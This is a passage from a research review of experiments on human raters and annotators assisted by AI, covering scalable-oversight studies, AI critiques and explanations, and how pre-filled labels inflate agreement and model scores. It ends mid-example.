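Data processing can also make a difference between interfaces look like a difference in judgement. The team's software at first discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers to the cultural questions because raters had typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded only 0.08% of the answers given through delegation, where the interface controlled the format. This error, which the researchers corrected and reported, had made delegation look much better than it was.

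The researchers scored people against the models' separate benchmark answers, so some raters may have seen good advice on an item counted as a model error, or bad advice on one counted as a success. If these mismatches were random, they would tend to make the two kinds of item look more alike and so hide copying.

The lack of search tools is a more specific worry because it made the advice worse than the benchmark answers on factual search and cultural questions. It can explain only part of the fall with top-N assistance. Unaided groups had corrected Sonnet on roughly 30 factual search items and 130 cultural ones. Even if assisted groups had lost all of those corrections, about 60 of the 220 losses would remain on other tasks. The same calculation can't rule out that the lack of search tools explains the whole fall with delegation, because the cultural questions alone offered almost enough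 corrections to account for it.

Copying remains the most plausible explanation for most of the pattern. With two different models and two forms of assistance, accuracy rose on items the models got right and fell on items they got wrong. A weaker group of raters would probably do worse on both kinds of item. But the size of the effect is uncertain, and an experiment with random assignment could well find a smaller effect.

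### Why Xu's and Shi's results differ on AI errors

In all three studies, raters who saw the AI's answers became more accurate where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, the change in their accuracy ranged from a small, uncertain gain in Xu and colleagues' study to a large fall in Shi and colleagues' study, even though both studies used top-N assistance.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies. The 5.3-point gain has a 95% range of about −3 to +14 points, based on its approximate standard error. Individual raters in the larger study lost 12.6 points on Sonnet's errors, averaged across the eight test sets, a loss well outside that range. The larger study's headline fall of 16.1 points is for group votes, so it slightly exaggerates the contrast.

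Copying a wrong suggestion lowers a rater's accuracy only if she would otherwise have been right. In Xu and colleagues' study, unaided majorities were right on about 25% of the AI's errors, compared with 36.7% for the groups in the larger study. Copying could therefore lower accuracy less in the smaller study. Many of its items were so hard that raters who adopted a wrong suggestion were often replacing a wrong answer of their own, which did not change their scores.

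Another difference is that Xu and colleagues tested assistance only on items the AI was unsure of, whereas Shi and colleagues included items where the model was confidently wrong. When the AI was unsure, raters may have found it easier to spot flaws in its explanation, or its other candidate answer may have looked nearly as good. When the model is confidently wrong, the only argument for the right answer may be weak. In one documented case, Sonnet's internal confidence in the wrong answer was 95%, and two of the three raters who saw its candidate answers chose that one, while all three unaided raters had been right.

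The model's low confidence may also have affected the measurements. Xu and colleagues classed an item as an AI error if the most common of GPT-5-mini's 20 answers was wrong, but they generated the two suggestions shown to raters with a separate request. An unsure model can easily give different answers to separate requests, and raters also saw its second choice, so they must sometimes have seen the right answer on an item classed as an AI error. Raters who copied that answer would have raised accuracy on those items and appeared to be using independent judgement.

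Xu and colleagues could use their existing data to check whether raters did more than adopt the AI's suggestions, by separating items where at least one suggestion was right from items where both were wrong. If the 5.3-point gain came only from the first group, it would not be evidence that raters had found anything the AI missed. If accuracy also rose where both suggestions were wrong, adopting a suggestion could not explain that rise.

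## Experiments with chat assistants, critiques and explanations

A chat assistant can argue for its verdict at length, answer objections and try a second argument if the first one fails. A rater who accepts a sound argument may have learned why its conclusion is true, which isn't copying. But she may accept an unsound argument just as readily if it is fluent and she can't see the mistake. So the definition of copying also has to include accepting unsound arguments as often as sound ones.

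People can feel they have learned something from an argument for a false conclusion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. It changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than people who heard the case against. But large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against the theory, and a later correction undid the effect of the false arguments. These participants were not raters checking an AI's work, but the result is a good reason not to measure an assistant's value by asking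 raters whether it helped them understand.

### People who outscored their chat assistant

The best-known early experiment with a chat assistant is in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, which Samuel Bowman and colleagues published in 2022. They used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. In this design, the AI model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then score the results. The participants are therefore in the position of overseers whose AI knows more than they do, but the experimenter can still find out when they are wrong. Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using questions with published answers instead of live experts.

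Participants answered four-option questions from two sets. MMLU consists of exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY's questions are about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question, too little time to read a whole story. They could chat freely with the assistant but could not search the web.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
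| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Majority vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The human figures come from only four people per question set, each of whom answered 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it. The researchers hired five people for each set but excluded one who scored far higher than the others without the model (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). These exclusions fit the design, which requires people who know less than the model, but they also removed the people the assistant was least likely to help.

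By the gain formula, someone who only copies can at best match the model's accuracy. These participants beat it by about ten points, so they were not simply copying, but they could have done this without judging any of the model's arguments. On MMLU, people who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57% alone. If they kept the answers they knew and took the model's answer on everything else, they would score between 76% and 80%, depending on which of the model's two accuracies applied. That is at least as good as the 75.4% participants actually scored. The calculation is somewhat generous, because it assumes that people can tell exactly which answers they know and that the model is equally accurate on the questions they don't know.

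Recchia and colleagues checked the original transcripts for signs that participants answered when they knew and deferred when they didn't. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. They were also less likely to be right if they had restarted the conversation, a technique meant to expose inconsistent answers. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues conclude that this strategy probably explains some of the gain.

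The transcripts fit this explanation, but they don't show that questioning the model was useless. People presumably asked more about hard questions, and they would have got more of those wrong anyway. The 399 answers came from only four people, but the statistical tests treat the answers as independent, which makes the pattern look more certain than it is.

On QuALITY, the length of the conversation had no clear relationship with accuracy. Recchia and colleagues point out that prior knowledge is little use for a story nobody has had time to read. Participants used the assistant differently on this task, asking it for a quotation that contained the answer, then searching the story to see whether the quotation was real and what surrounded it. The quotations let them check the assistant's answer, much like the evidence that helped Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers. Of the two results, the QuALITY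 one is better evidence that a chat assistant can improve people's judgement.

Participants did not always know when the assistant had misled them. On MMLU, access to the assistant raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy. On the 84 questions where the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence of 99%, that answer was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues report that participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they could not look them up.

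### Looking for errors in an AI that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which prior knowledge would help less. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Each question had two possible answers. They told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and chose the questions so that it was right on exactly 75%.

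In the first experiment, 192 people recruited on Prolific each answered four questions. They gave an answer with a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. The instructions recommended techniques that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful, such as asking for specific facts before the answer.

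Participants' first answers were right 55% of the time and their final answers 71%, significantly below the model's 75%. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model answered wrong, and 72 of them (about 38%) finished with the right answer to it. On the other questions, about 82% of final answers were right. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which the participant finished with the right answer and the model had been wrong.

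Many of those 72 successes had little to do with scrutiny. In 20 of them, the chatbot argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers tested it beforehand. A participant who copied it would have appeared to catch an error. Another 12 involved mistakes in entering the answer, outside help, prior knowledge or no useful information. In the remaining 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from what it told them, or both. People therefore scrutinised the model successfully on about one in five of the questions it got wrong.

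People who read arguments for both answers were more accurate where the model was wrong, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss where it was right. But the group's overall accuracy (73%, compared with 69%) did not improve significantly more than the other group's, and the comparison on the model's errors was exploratory. The result is still more encouraging than that of Jain and colleagues, who found that opposing reports made no significant difference. Being able to then question the model about the arguments may have helped.

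The second experiment gave people much more time and let them look things up. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without other AI tools, and gave a final probability. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

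| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% | – |
| GPT-4's answer, then online research (control) | 74% | 4 points |
| The same, with suggested research questions | 73% | 6 points |
| Online research only (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |

The suggested research questions did not help. In the first wave of 67 people, those who had them did slightly worse (72% compared with 74%). This difference disappeared in the second wave, where participants earned $15 for each right answer, but that wave was smaller and its instructions had other changes. Legal, medical and language experts judged that only 39% of the questions written for GPT-4's wrong answers would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. This is a problem for any method in which a model helps people check its own work, because a model that misinterprets a question may also fail to identify the weak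 points in its answer.

The spread of scores is more revealing than the averages. Someone who always took GPT-4's answer would score 75%, and most people in the control group finished within two or three questions of that. Scores varied far more among the ten people who researched without seeing GPT-4's answers. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The AI's answers may therefore have raised the scores of weak researchers and lowered those of strong ones, but this is only tentative because the group of ten was too small and wasn't randomly assigned.

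Even so, the freelancers had room to do better. If unaided researchers and GPT-4 had made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right on 93% of questions (1 − 0.27 × 0.25). Their mistakes probably overlapped, but it is unlikely that they overlapped so much that the freelancers could not have improved.

### How "mostly right" shapes the search

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident again after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Research was of some use, because it raised confidence in right answers more than in wrong ones. But if it had worked as a check, confidence in wrong answers should have fallen.

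The participants' own notes show how the search went wrong. One person, having found "no information which specifically disputed" the AI's answer, concluded that it must be correct. Whether that is a good inference depends on how likely the search was to find a problem. Take someone who begins 75% sure that the AI is right, and whose research never turns up a false objection. If her research would expose a wrong answer 80% of the time, finding nothing should raise her confidence to 94%:

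0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.94

If it would expose a wrong answer only 10% of the time, finding nothing should leave her at 77%:

0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.77

Someone with no legal training who spends 20 minutes reading about hearsay is probably closer to the second case, mistaking a weak search for a strong one.

People can also check the wrong parts of an answer. One question was which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two differed in a single word, which GPT-4 said meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. One suggested research question was whether the opening words, which were the same in both sentences, meant "At the funeral, I". Confirming this could not help anyone choose between them. But a participant who looked it up would have found that the AI was right about those words, and might have trusted the rest of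 its answer more.

Another participant could not settle a legal question and leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". This is a sensible way to choose an answer, but it is circular as a check on the AI, because she judged this answer by the AI's general record. An employer who already knew that record would learn nothing from her agreement.

Misleading web pages, as well as confirmation bias, could explain this result. GPT-4 may have been wrong on these questions because it had learned from pages similar to the ones people found. If so, the ten people who researched without seeing its answers should have done badly on the same questions. The experiment also had no group who believed that the AI was often wrong, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from being told that it was mostly right. Varying what people are told about the AI while keeping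 its answers the same could test this.

### Critiques and false alarms

A critique gives the rater a more specific task than an argument for an answer does, because she has to decide whether a supposed flaw is real. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to list the flaws in short summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. Some people worked alone, and others saw eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt with a click and edit. The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the others, either doing their best or deliberately planting a subtle flaw.

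People with critiques listed about 50% more flaws. On the summaries with planted flaws, they found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people working alone. That gain is valuable because the researchers knew the flaw was there, but it doesn't show how people found it. Someone who adopted every critique would also have found the planted flaw whenever the model did.

Assisted people took most of the flaws they listed from the model, and edited only 15% of those. Saunders and colleagues say that people adopted about as many critiques from the model as they found in total without help. Since the total rose by only about half with assistance, people must have written roughly half as many critiques of their own as they did without help. They would no doubt have found some of the adopted flaws anyway, so this may be a sensible way to save effort.

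To check whether people were accepting invalid critiques, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to judge which critiques were valid. The share was nearly the same with help (71%) as without it (73%). This is reassuring, but people gave more critiques with help, so the number of invalid ones rose too. From the published figures, valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

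False alarms matter because a rater who simply becomes more suspicious will also find more flaws. Imagine a reviewer who checks 100 programs, 20 of which contain a serious bug. These are her results before and after she gets an AI critic:

| | Alone | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs rejected | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Sound programs rejected | 8 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Right decisions | 82 | 75 |

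With the critic, she catches 50% more bugs but makes seven fewer correct decisions overall. If every program in the test had contained a bug, the experiment would have measured only the first row. At these rates, the critic would raise her accuracy only if more than 37.5% of programs contained bugs. An organisation may still prefer the second column if a missed bug does far more harm than a needless rejection, but that would not mean she judges code better.

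In Saunders and colleagues' study, critiques made people harsher on ordinary summaries too. Without critiques, they found fault with 54% of the model's summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. With critiques, they found fault with 78% and the average rating fell to 4.9. There was no answer key for these summaries, so the ratings can't show whether people were noticing real flaws or accepting trivial ones. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that the task was also fairly easy, since people needed only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary.

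McAleese and colleagues applied the same idea to computer code two years later, with a GPT-4-based model called CriticGPT. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one, so that the bugs' locations were known. They then compared critiques by people, by models, and by people starting from a CriticGPT draft. Other contractors, who did not know where a critique came from, rated how complete it was and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints.

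CriticGPT alone caught many more of the inserted bugs than people did. On a set of naturally occurring bugs, people with CriticGPT wrote much more complete critiques than people alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. The gain in completeness could therefore have come entirely from CriticGPT's draft. People improved on the draft by removing false claims. Teams made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone, though more than people alone. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors often deleted the model's comments, but less often added their own.

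A contractor who deleted comments at random would remove false claims, but also comments that identified real bugs. McAleese and colleagues varied the length of CriticGPT's critiques and found that longer ones caught more bugs but contained more false claims. The teams achieved a better balance between catching bugs and avoiding false claims than the model did at any length tested. This is good evidence that people distinguished between suggestions, deleting false comments more readily than true ones. One weakness is that the raters came from the same pool of contractors, so a plausible false claim that fooled the reviewer might also have fooled the rater.

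A second comparison in the same study does not measure false alarms. The researchers ran a version of CriticGPT on answers that a first contractor had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor saw the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. But the 24% covers only the answers CriticGPT flagged, which may have been worse than the rest. Nobody had an independent record of which answers were faulty, so the comparison can't rule out that some second contractors accepted mistaken critiques.

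OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* also reports that contractors preferred the teams' critiques to an unaided person's more than 60% of the time. This preference has the same limitation, because a long, confident critique can appeal to people whether or not it is right. Tao and colleagues' experiment avoided this problem by using equal numbers of sound and flawed suggestions, so students could not do well just by accepting more or fewer of them.

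### Explanations that are convincing and wrong

A wrong explanation can lead a rater to accept something false, rather than to reject something sound as a critique can. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims were written to be hard to judge, and half were true. Sixteen people saw only the claim. The others also saw either Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict, a pair of explanations arguing for each side, or the passages and the single explanation together. ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

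| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, people with the explanation scored 74% and people with the passages 73%, and those with the explanation took less than half as long. But on claims where ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than chance. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so the wrong explanations don't seem to have made them suspicious.

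Si and colleagues describe the fall from 49% to 35% as significant, but with 16 people in each group, the published standard deviations give a two-sided p-value of about 0.09, which is borderline. People also resisted some of the wrong explanations instead of purely copying them. The explanations corrected about 67% of the answers people would otherwise have got wrong and led them to get wrong about 29% of the answers they would otherwise have got right, whereas copying would make these two shares equal.

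When people correctly rejected ChatGPT's verdict, the most common reason they gave in their comments (41%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT rejected the claim that a man named Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, but then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and been buried in the Bronx. A reader could notice this contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes. People who also had the passages relied mostly on those, and used contradictions in only 16% of their correct rejections.

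Reading explanations for both sides removed the harm from wrong explanations, but also much of the benefit from right ones. Compared with a single explanation, it raised accuracy by 21 points where ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 where ChatGPT was right. On those figures, showing both sides improves accuracy overall only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. People usually picked the side that seemed more convincing, which is risky when a model can write a good case for anything. For example, ChatGPT's explanation supporting the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins simply asserted that he did. Some people believed it, even though the opposing explanation correctly ranked him fifth.

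Passages and two-sided explanations both improved accuracy where ChatGPT was right without lowering it where ChatGPT was wrong. Passages gave the larger improvement (18 points compared with 12). Adding ChatGPT's explanation to the passages seemed to bring back some of the harm where ChatGPT was wrong (43% accuracy, compared with 54% for passages alone), though with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern with quotations and verdicts in a larger study with newer models.

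*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people can use contradictions and sources to decide when to trust an AI. The study began by having people think aloud as they read a model's answers. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, including wrong ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce reliance on wrong answers if people noticed them. Links to sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People seem to have got real information from the sources, because links that only made answers look more respectable would have increased reliance on both.

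Contradictions are the less dependable of these two cues. Many of Recchia and colleagues' participants caught GPT-3.5's mistakes by noticing contradictions, as did many of Si and colleagues' participants with ChatGPT, but both models often contradicted themselves. Recchia and colleagues warn that this approach would fail against a model that was consistently mistaken or skilled at deceiving. A source that the AI did not write can still expose the mistake, as long as the rater reads it for information about the question and not just for signs that the AI was right.

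## Studies of annotators who edit labels filled in by AI

In many data-labelling jobs, a model first labels each text, image or video, and annotators then accept or correct these labels, which researchers call pre-annotations. A rater who reads an AI's explanation still has to enter her own verdict, but an annotator who is tired or unsure can leave a label unchanged, which counts as agreement.

Annotators were correcting labels filled in by programs long before chatbots. According to *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the team behind the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English sentences with grammatical labels, reported in 1993 that correcting a program's output was faster than labelling from scratch and gave better labels. Developers use such labels to train models and to test them, so a mistake that annotators leave in can harm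 both.

### Why agreement with the AI proves little

Labelling projects often report how closely the final labels agree with the AI's, or how closely the annotators agree with each other. Copying the AI's labels raises both figures, even when those labels are wrong. For example, if five annotators each accept a random 90% of the AI's labels, all five will accept, and so agree on, about 59% of them (0.9⁵).

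In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbots, an AI judge and the majority of human annotators initially had an agreement score of 0.79. The annotators then reviewed only the items where they differed from the AI. They saw its label and reasons, and said whether the label was acceptable. The score rose to 0.97. It could hardly have fallen, because nobody reviewed the items on which they had agreed. The researchers warn against treating the second score as independent agreement.

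A middling acceptance rate is no more informative. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a project to relabel ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures for testing image recognition. On a set of hard images where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, the annotators adopted its answer or combined it with their own in about half of the cases. The researchers conclude that people and AI do better together than either does alone. That may be true, but annotators who copied GPT-4o's answer in half of these cases without checking it would produce the same rate.

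### Suggested labels on a subjective task

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared annotators who saw an AI's labels with those who did not. They hired 410 people on Prolific and collected more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about the pandemic. Five people read each quotation and chose from 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for a speaker whose relatives had influenced a health decision.

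One group of annotators worked without help. Two groups saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text under the quotation, one with a note that they came from an AI and one without. A fourth group saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted in the form. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also applied.

| Annotators applying the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
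| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% comes from the group with pre-highlighted labels. Schroeder and colleagues describe the rise from 8% to 38% as a rise in full consensus, but their formula counts only labels that GPT-4 suggested, so it leaves out any label that all five people chose and GPT-4 missed. The figures therefore measure how far people moved towards GPT-4 rather than how much they agreed overall.

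The suggestions did not make people faster, although people may have spent some of the extra time answering an added question about how useful the suggestions were. People with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They did about as well as the unaided group on built-in comprehension questions. However, the researchers had chosen those questions because nearly everyone in an earlier test gave the same answer, so the questions could not detect whether people read the harder quotations less carefully.

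The suggestions also changed what someone would learn from the data. A majority of annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotations without suggestions, and to 19 with GPT-4's labels shown as text. A health department reading the second set of labels would think that evidence played a much larger part in people's decisions about vaccines.

### How a model's score rises without the model improving

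Suppose an AI labels 1,000 online comments as hostile or not hostile, and 700 of its labels match those annotators would have chosen on their own. The AI scores 70% against the annotators' unaided labels.

The developer instead shows the annotators the AI's labels and asks them to correct mistakes. They keep the 700. Of the other 300, they change 120 and keep 180. The developer uses the result as the answer key and scores the AI against it. The AI's labels are the same as before, but they now match the key on 880 comments, so it scores 88%.

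If *m* is the share of items on which the AI matches unaided annotators, and *s* is the share of the remaining items on which they accept its label, then:

apparent score = *m* + *s*(1 − *m*)

Here that is 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.88. If the annotators accept everything, the AI scores 100%, however bad it is.

The AI's extra 18 points are justified if it labelled those 180 comments correctly and the annotators would have got them wrong without its suggestions. If the AI was wrong, the answer key now counts its mistakes as correct, and any other model that labels those comments correctly will be marked wrong.

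Schroeder and colleagues measured on real data how much a model's score rises when the answer key comes from people who have seen its labels. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model applies labels that are not in the key or misses labels that are. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its labels as text. When the suggestions came from Meta's Llama 3.1, that model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

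Some of this rise may be justified, because annotators working without AI overlook labels that belong. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label what sentences reveal about their speakers, people working through large batches seldom applied a label wrongly but often missed about half of the places where it belonged. A language model found some of the labels they missed. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent record of the right labels, so they could not tell when the AI had usefully reminded people of a label and when people had accepted its mistakes.

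Berzak and colleagues came closer to separating the two in 2016, using two parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. For each of 360 sentences, one trained student wrote the labels from scratch and a second checked them. A third student corrected the output of one parser, Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of the other, RBG. The students who checked or corrected labels did not know whether a person or a program had produced them. The table gives each parser's score, out of 100, against each of the three resulting sets of labels.

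| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch by people | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

Each parser gained six or seven points on the key made by correcting its own output, but only two or three on the key made from the other parser's output. If correction had simply produced better labels, both parsers should have gained about equally from either key. A fifth student, who did not know the sources, then compared the keys where they differed and preferred the labels written from scratch in 57% to 64% of cases. The five students had trained together, so the fifth may have shared the others' habits. Even so, the result suggests that much of the rise came from parser mistakes that the students had approved.

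The choice of answer key can also exaggerate how much an AI helps people. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI. The AI had been trained on labels from the same public archive as the X-rays. Against the archive's labels, the AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A certified radiologist and two trainees then graded the images independently and judged 23 too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant.

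The original gain may still have been real. With barely half as many images, a real effect of the same size could easily miss significance, and the estimated odds ratios were similar (1.23 and 1.16). The three readers also often disagreed with each other. But a team that had used only the archive's labels would have reported a clear benefit, with no way of knowing how much of it depended on the AI and the answer key sharing a source.

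### Emissions figures with known errors

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with right answers. They asked 2,784 people in the United States, again from Prolific, to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves. Each participant saw ten tables, one at a time, and judged whether the figure given for each was correct. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those had a wrong figure.

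Half of the annotators, chosen at random, had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They flagged fewer figures than the other annotators, missing more errors but also rejecting fewer correct figures. Beck and colleagues describe this as reduced engagement, but accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the two groups showed no difference in a statistical model that adjusted for the annotators' characteristics.

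The requirement therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to object, but no worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. Some probably wanted to avoid the typing. Others may have looked for a replacement value and found that the AI's figure was right. An employer who mainly wants to catch errors would still miss some because of the requirement. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them.

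The researchers also made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, again at random. This had no clear effect on how people handled the other seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have arrived with firm opinions of AI, or may have judged each table afresh. Many may also have missed the early errors, as participants in Jones and colleagues' study did when they got no feedback. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference either.

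A week before the task, 1,230 of the annotators had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. They also rejected more of the correct figures, so they may just have been more suspicious. Suspicion helped in this experiment, because someone who rejected all seven figures would have scored 57%, while someone who accepted them all would have scored 43%.

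If the AI is seldom wrong, the same suspicion could make annotators lose more right answers than they gain, as in the example of the code reviewer with an AI critic. Beck and colleagues' result is a reason to find out what annotators think of AI, but it does not show that sceptics are better judges.

How often annotators caught the AI's errors depended heavily on the kind of error. They spotted 82% of figures with a slip such as two swapped digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could not recognise without applying the reporting rules. Most annotators (79%) also rejected one correct figure that looked wrong to people who did not know those rules. Annotators could correct the AI when the table in front of them showed the right answer, but many lacked the knowledge to correct it otherwise.

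### A consensus that includes the assisted annotators

Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*. Eighteen university volunteers divided videos into segments and marked each segment as normal or abnormal (a crime, an accident or a catastrophe). Each volunteer annotated five videos with AI-suggested segments and five without. They took an average of 146 seconds per video with suggestions and 190 without, and the researchers found no loss of quality.

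Gutiérrez and colleagues had no answer key, as they acknowledge, so they had six people label each of the 30 videos and used the segments on which most of them agreed as a consensus baseline. They reasoned that if people were passively accepting the AI's mistakes, their labels would move away from this consensus. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance, people's labels scored 0.64 with suggestions and 0.63 without.

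But three of the six people behind each baseline had seen the suggestions. For example, if a fight ends 50 seconds into a video but the AI marks the end at 40, the three assisted annotators might accept 40 while the other three answer 48, 50 and 53. The largest group of matching answers is at 40, so the AI's mistake becomes the consensus, and the assisted annotators match it better than the person who correctly answered 50. Copying can therefore keep people close to the consensus, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the assisted annotators checked the suggestions.

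The study's other measures have the same weakness. Assisted annotators agreed with each other more than unassisted ones did (0.67 compared with 0.62). Gutiérrez and colleagues think the suggestions helped annotators settle on clearer boundaries, but annotators would also agree more if they kept the AI's boundaries. The assisted segments also scored higher for coherence, but the score was calculated with the same family of image models that produced the suggestions.

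None of this shows that the labels got worse. The researchers have released their data, so someone could rescore it by comparing each annotator only with other people who labelled the same video without suggestions. But with 18 annotators and three unassisted people per video, this would probably detect only a large effect.

### Unaided labels and known errors

Schroeder and colleagues included annotators who never saw the suggestions, so they could measure how much the suggestions changed people's labels. They did not know which labels were right, so they could not tell whether people adopted right labels more readily than wrong ones. Beck and colleagues knew which figures were wrong but had no unaided group. Their annotators accepted nearly a quarter of the figures copied from the wrong year or category, but some annotators might have misread the table in the same way without AI.

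A project can check whether suggestions sway its annotators by having a small sample labelled without them. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators name objects in photographs after seeing a name proposed by an earlier annotator rather than an AI. The researchers then collected a small set of names without proposals for comparison. Proposals clearly drew people towards the proposed name in a collection of everyday photographs but had little or no effect in one of street scenes, so a project that assumed either result for its own images could be badly wrong.

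Such a comparison can also favour filled-in labels. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a language model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts and agreed with 70% to 80% of them. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. Heavy copying should have led to a much larger drop, unless the annotators' own judgements were already close to the model's. Two people and 40 texts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the comparison is better evidence of independent judgement than the video study's consensus.

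Unaided labels can still be wrong on the same items as the AI's. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI judges against human annotators, points out that an AI that repeats people's errors will agree with them, a limit of every test that uses human labels as its reference. Only items with independently established answers can reveal a mistake that people and the AI share. Some projects create such items by planting errors, as *WarBias* (2026) did in about one in ten of the cards its annotators reviewed.

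## What raters can do after the assistance is removed

In a withdrawal test, the experimenter measures how accurately people judge alone, has them work with AI for a while, and then measures them alone again. People have no AI suggestions to copy in the second measurement, so their scores reflect what they can do by themselves. The second measurement needs new items, because people may remember answers from the first. The experiment also needs a comparison group that does the same work without AI, because people improve with practice, as Jain and colleagues' unaided fact-checkers seem to have done.

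Suppose two groups of fact-checkers both score 60% at the start. One group spends a month with an AI tool, scores 80% while using it, and scores 66% after the employer takes it away. The other group works without the tool all month and scores 70% at the end.

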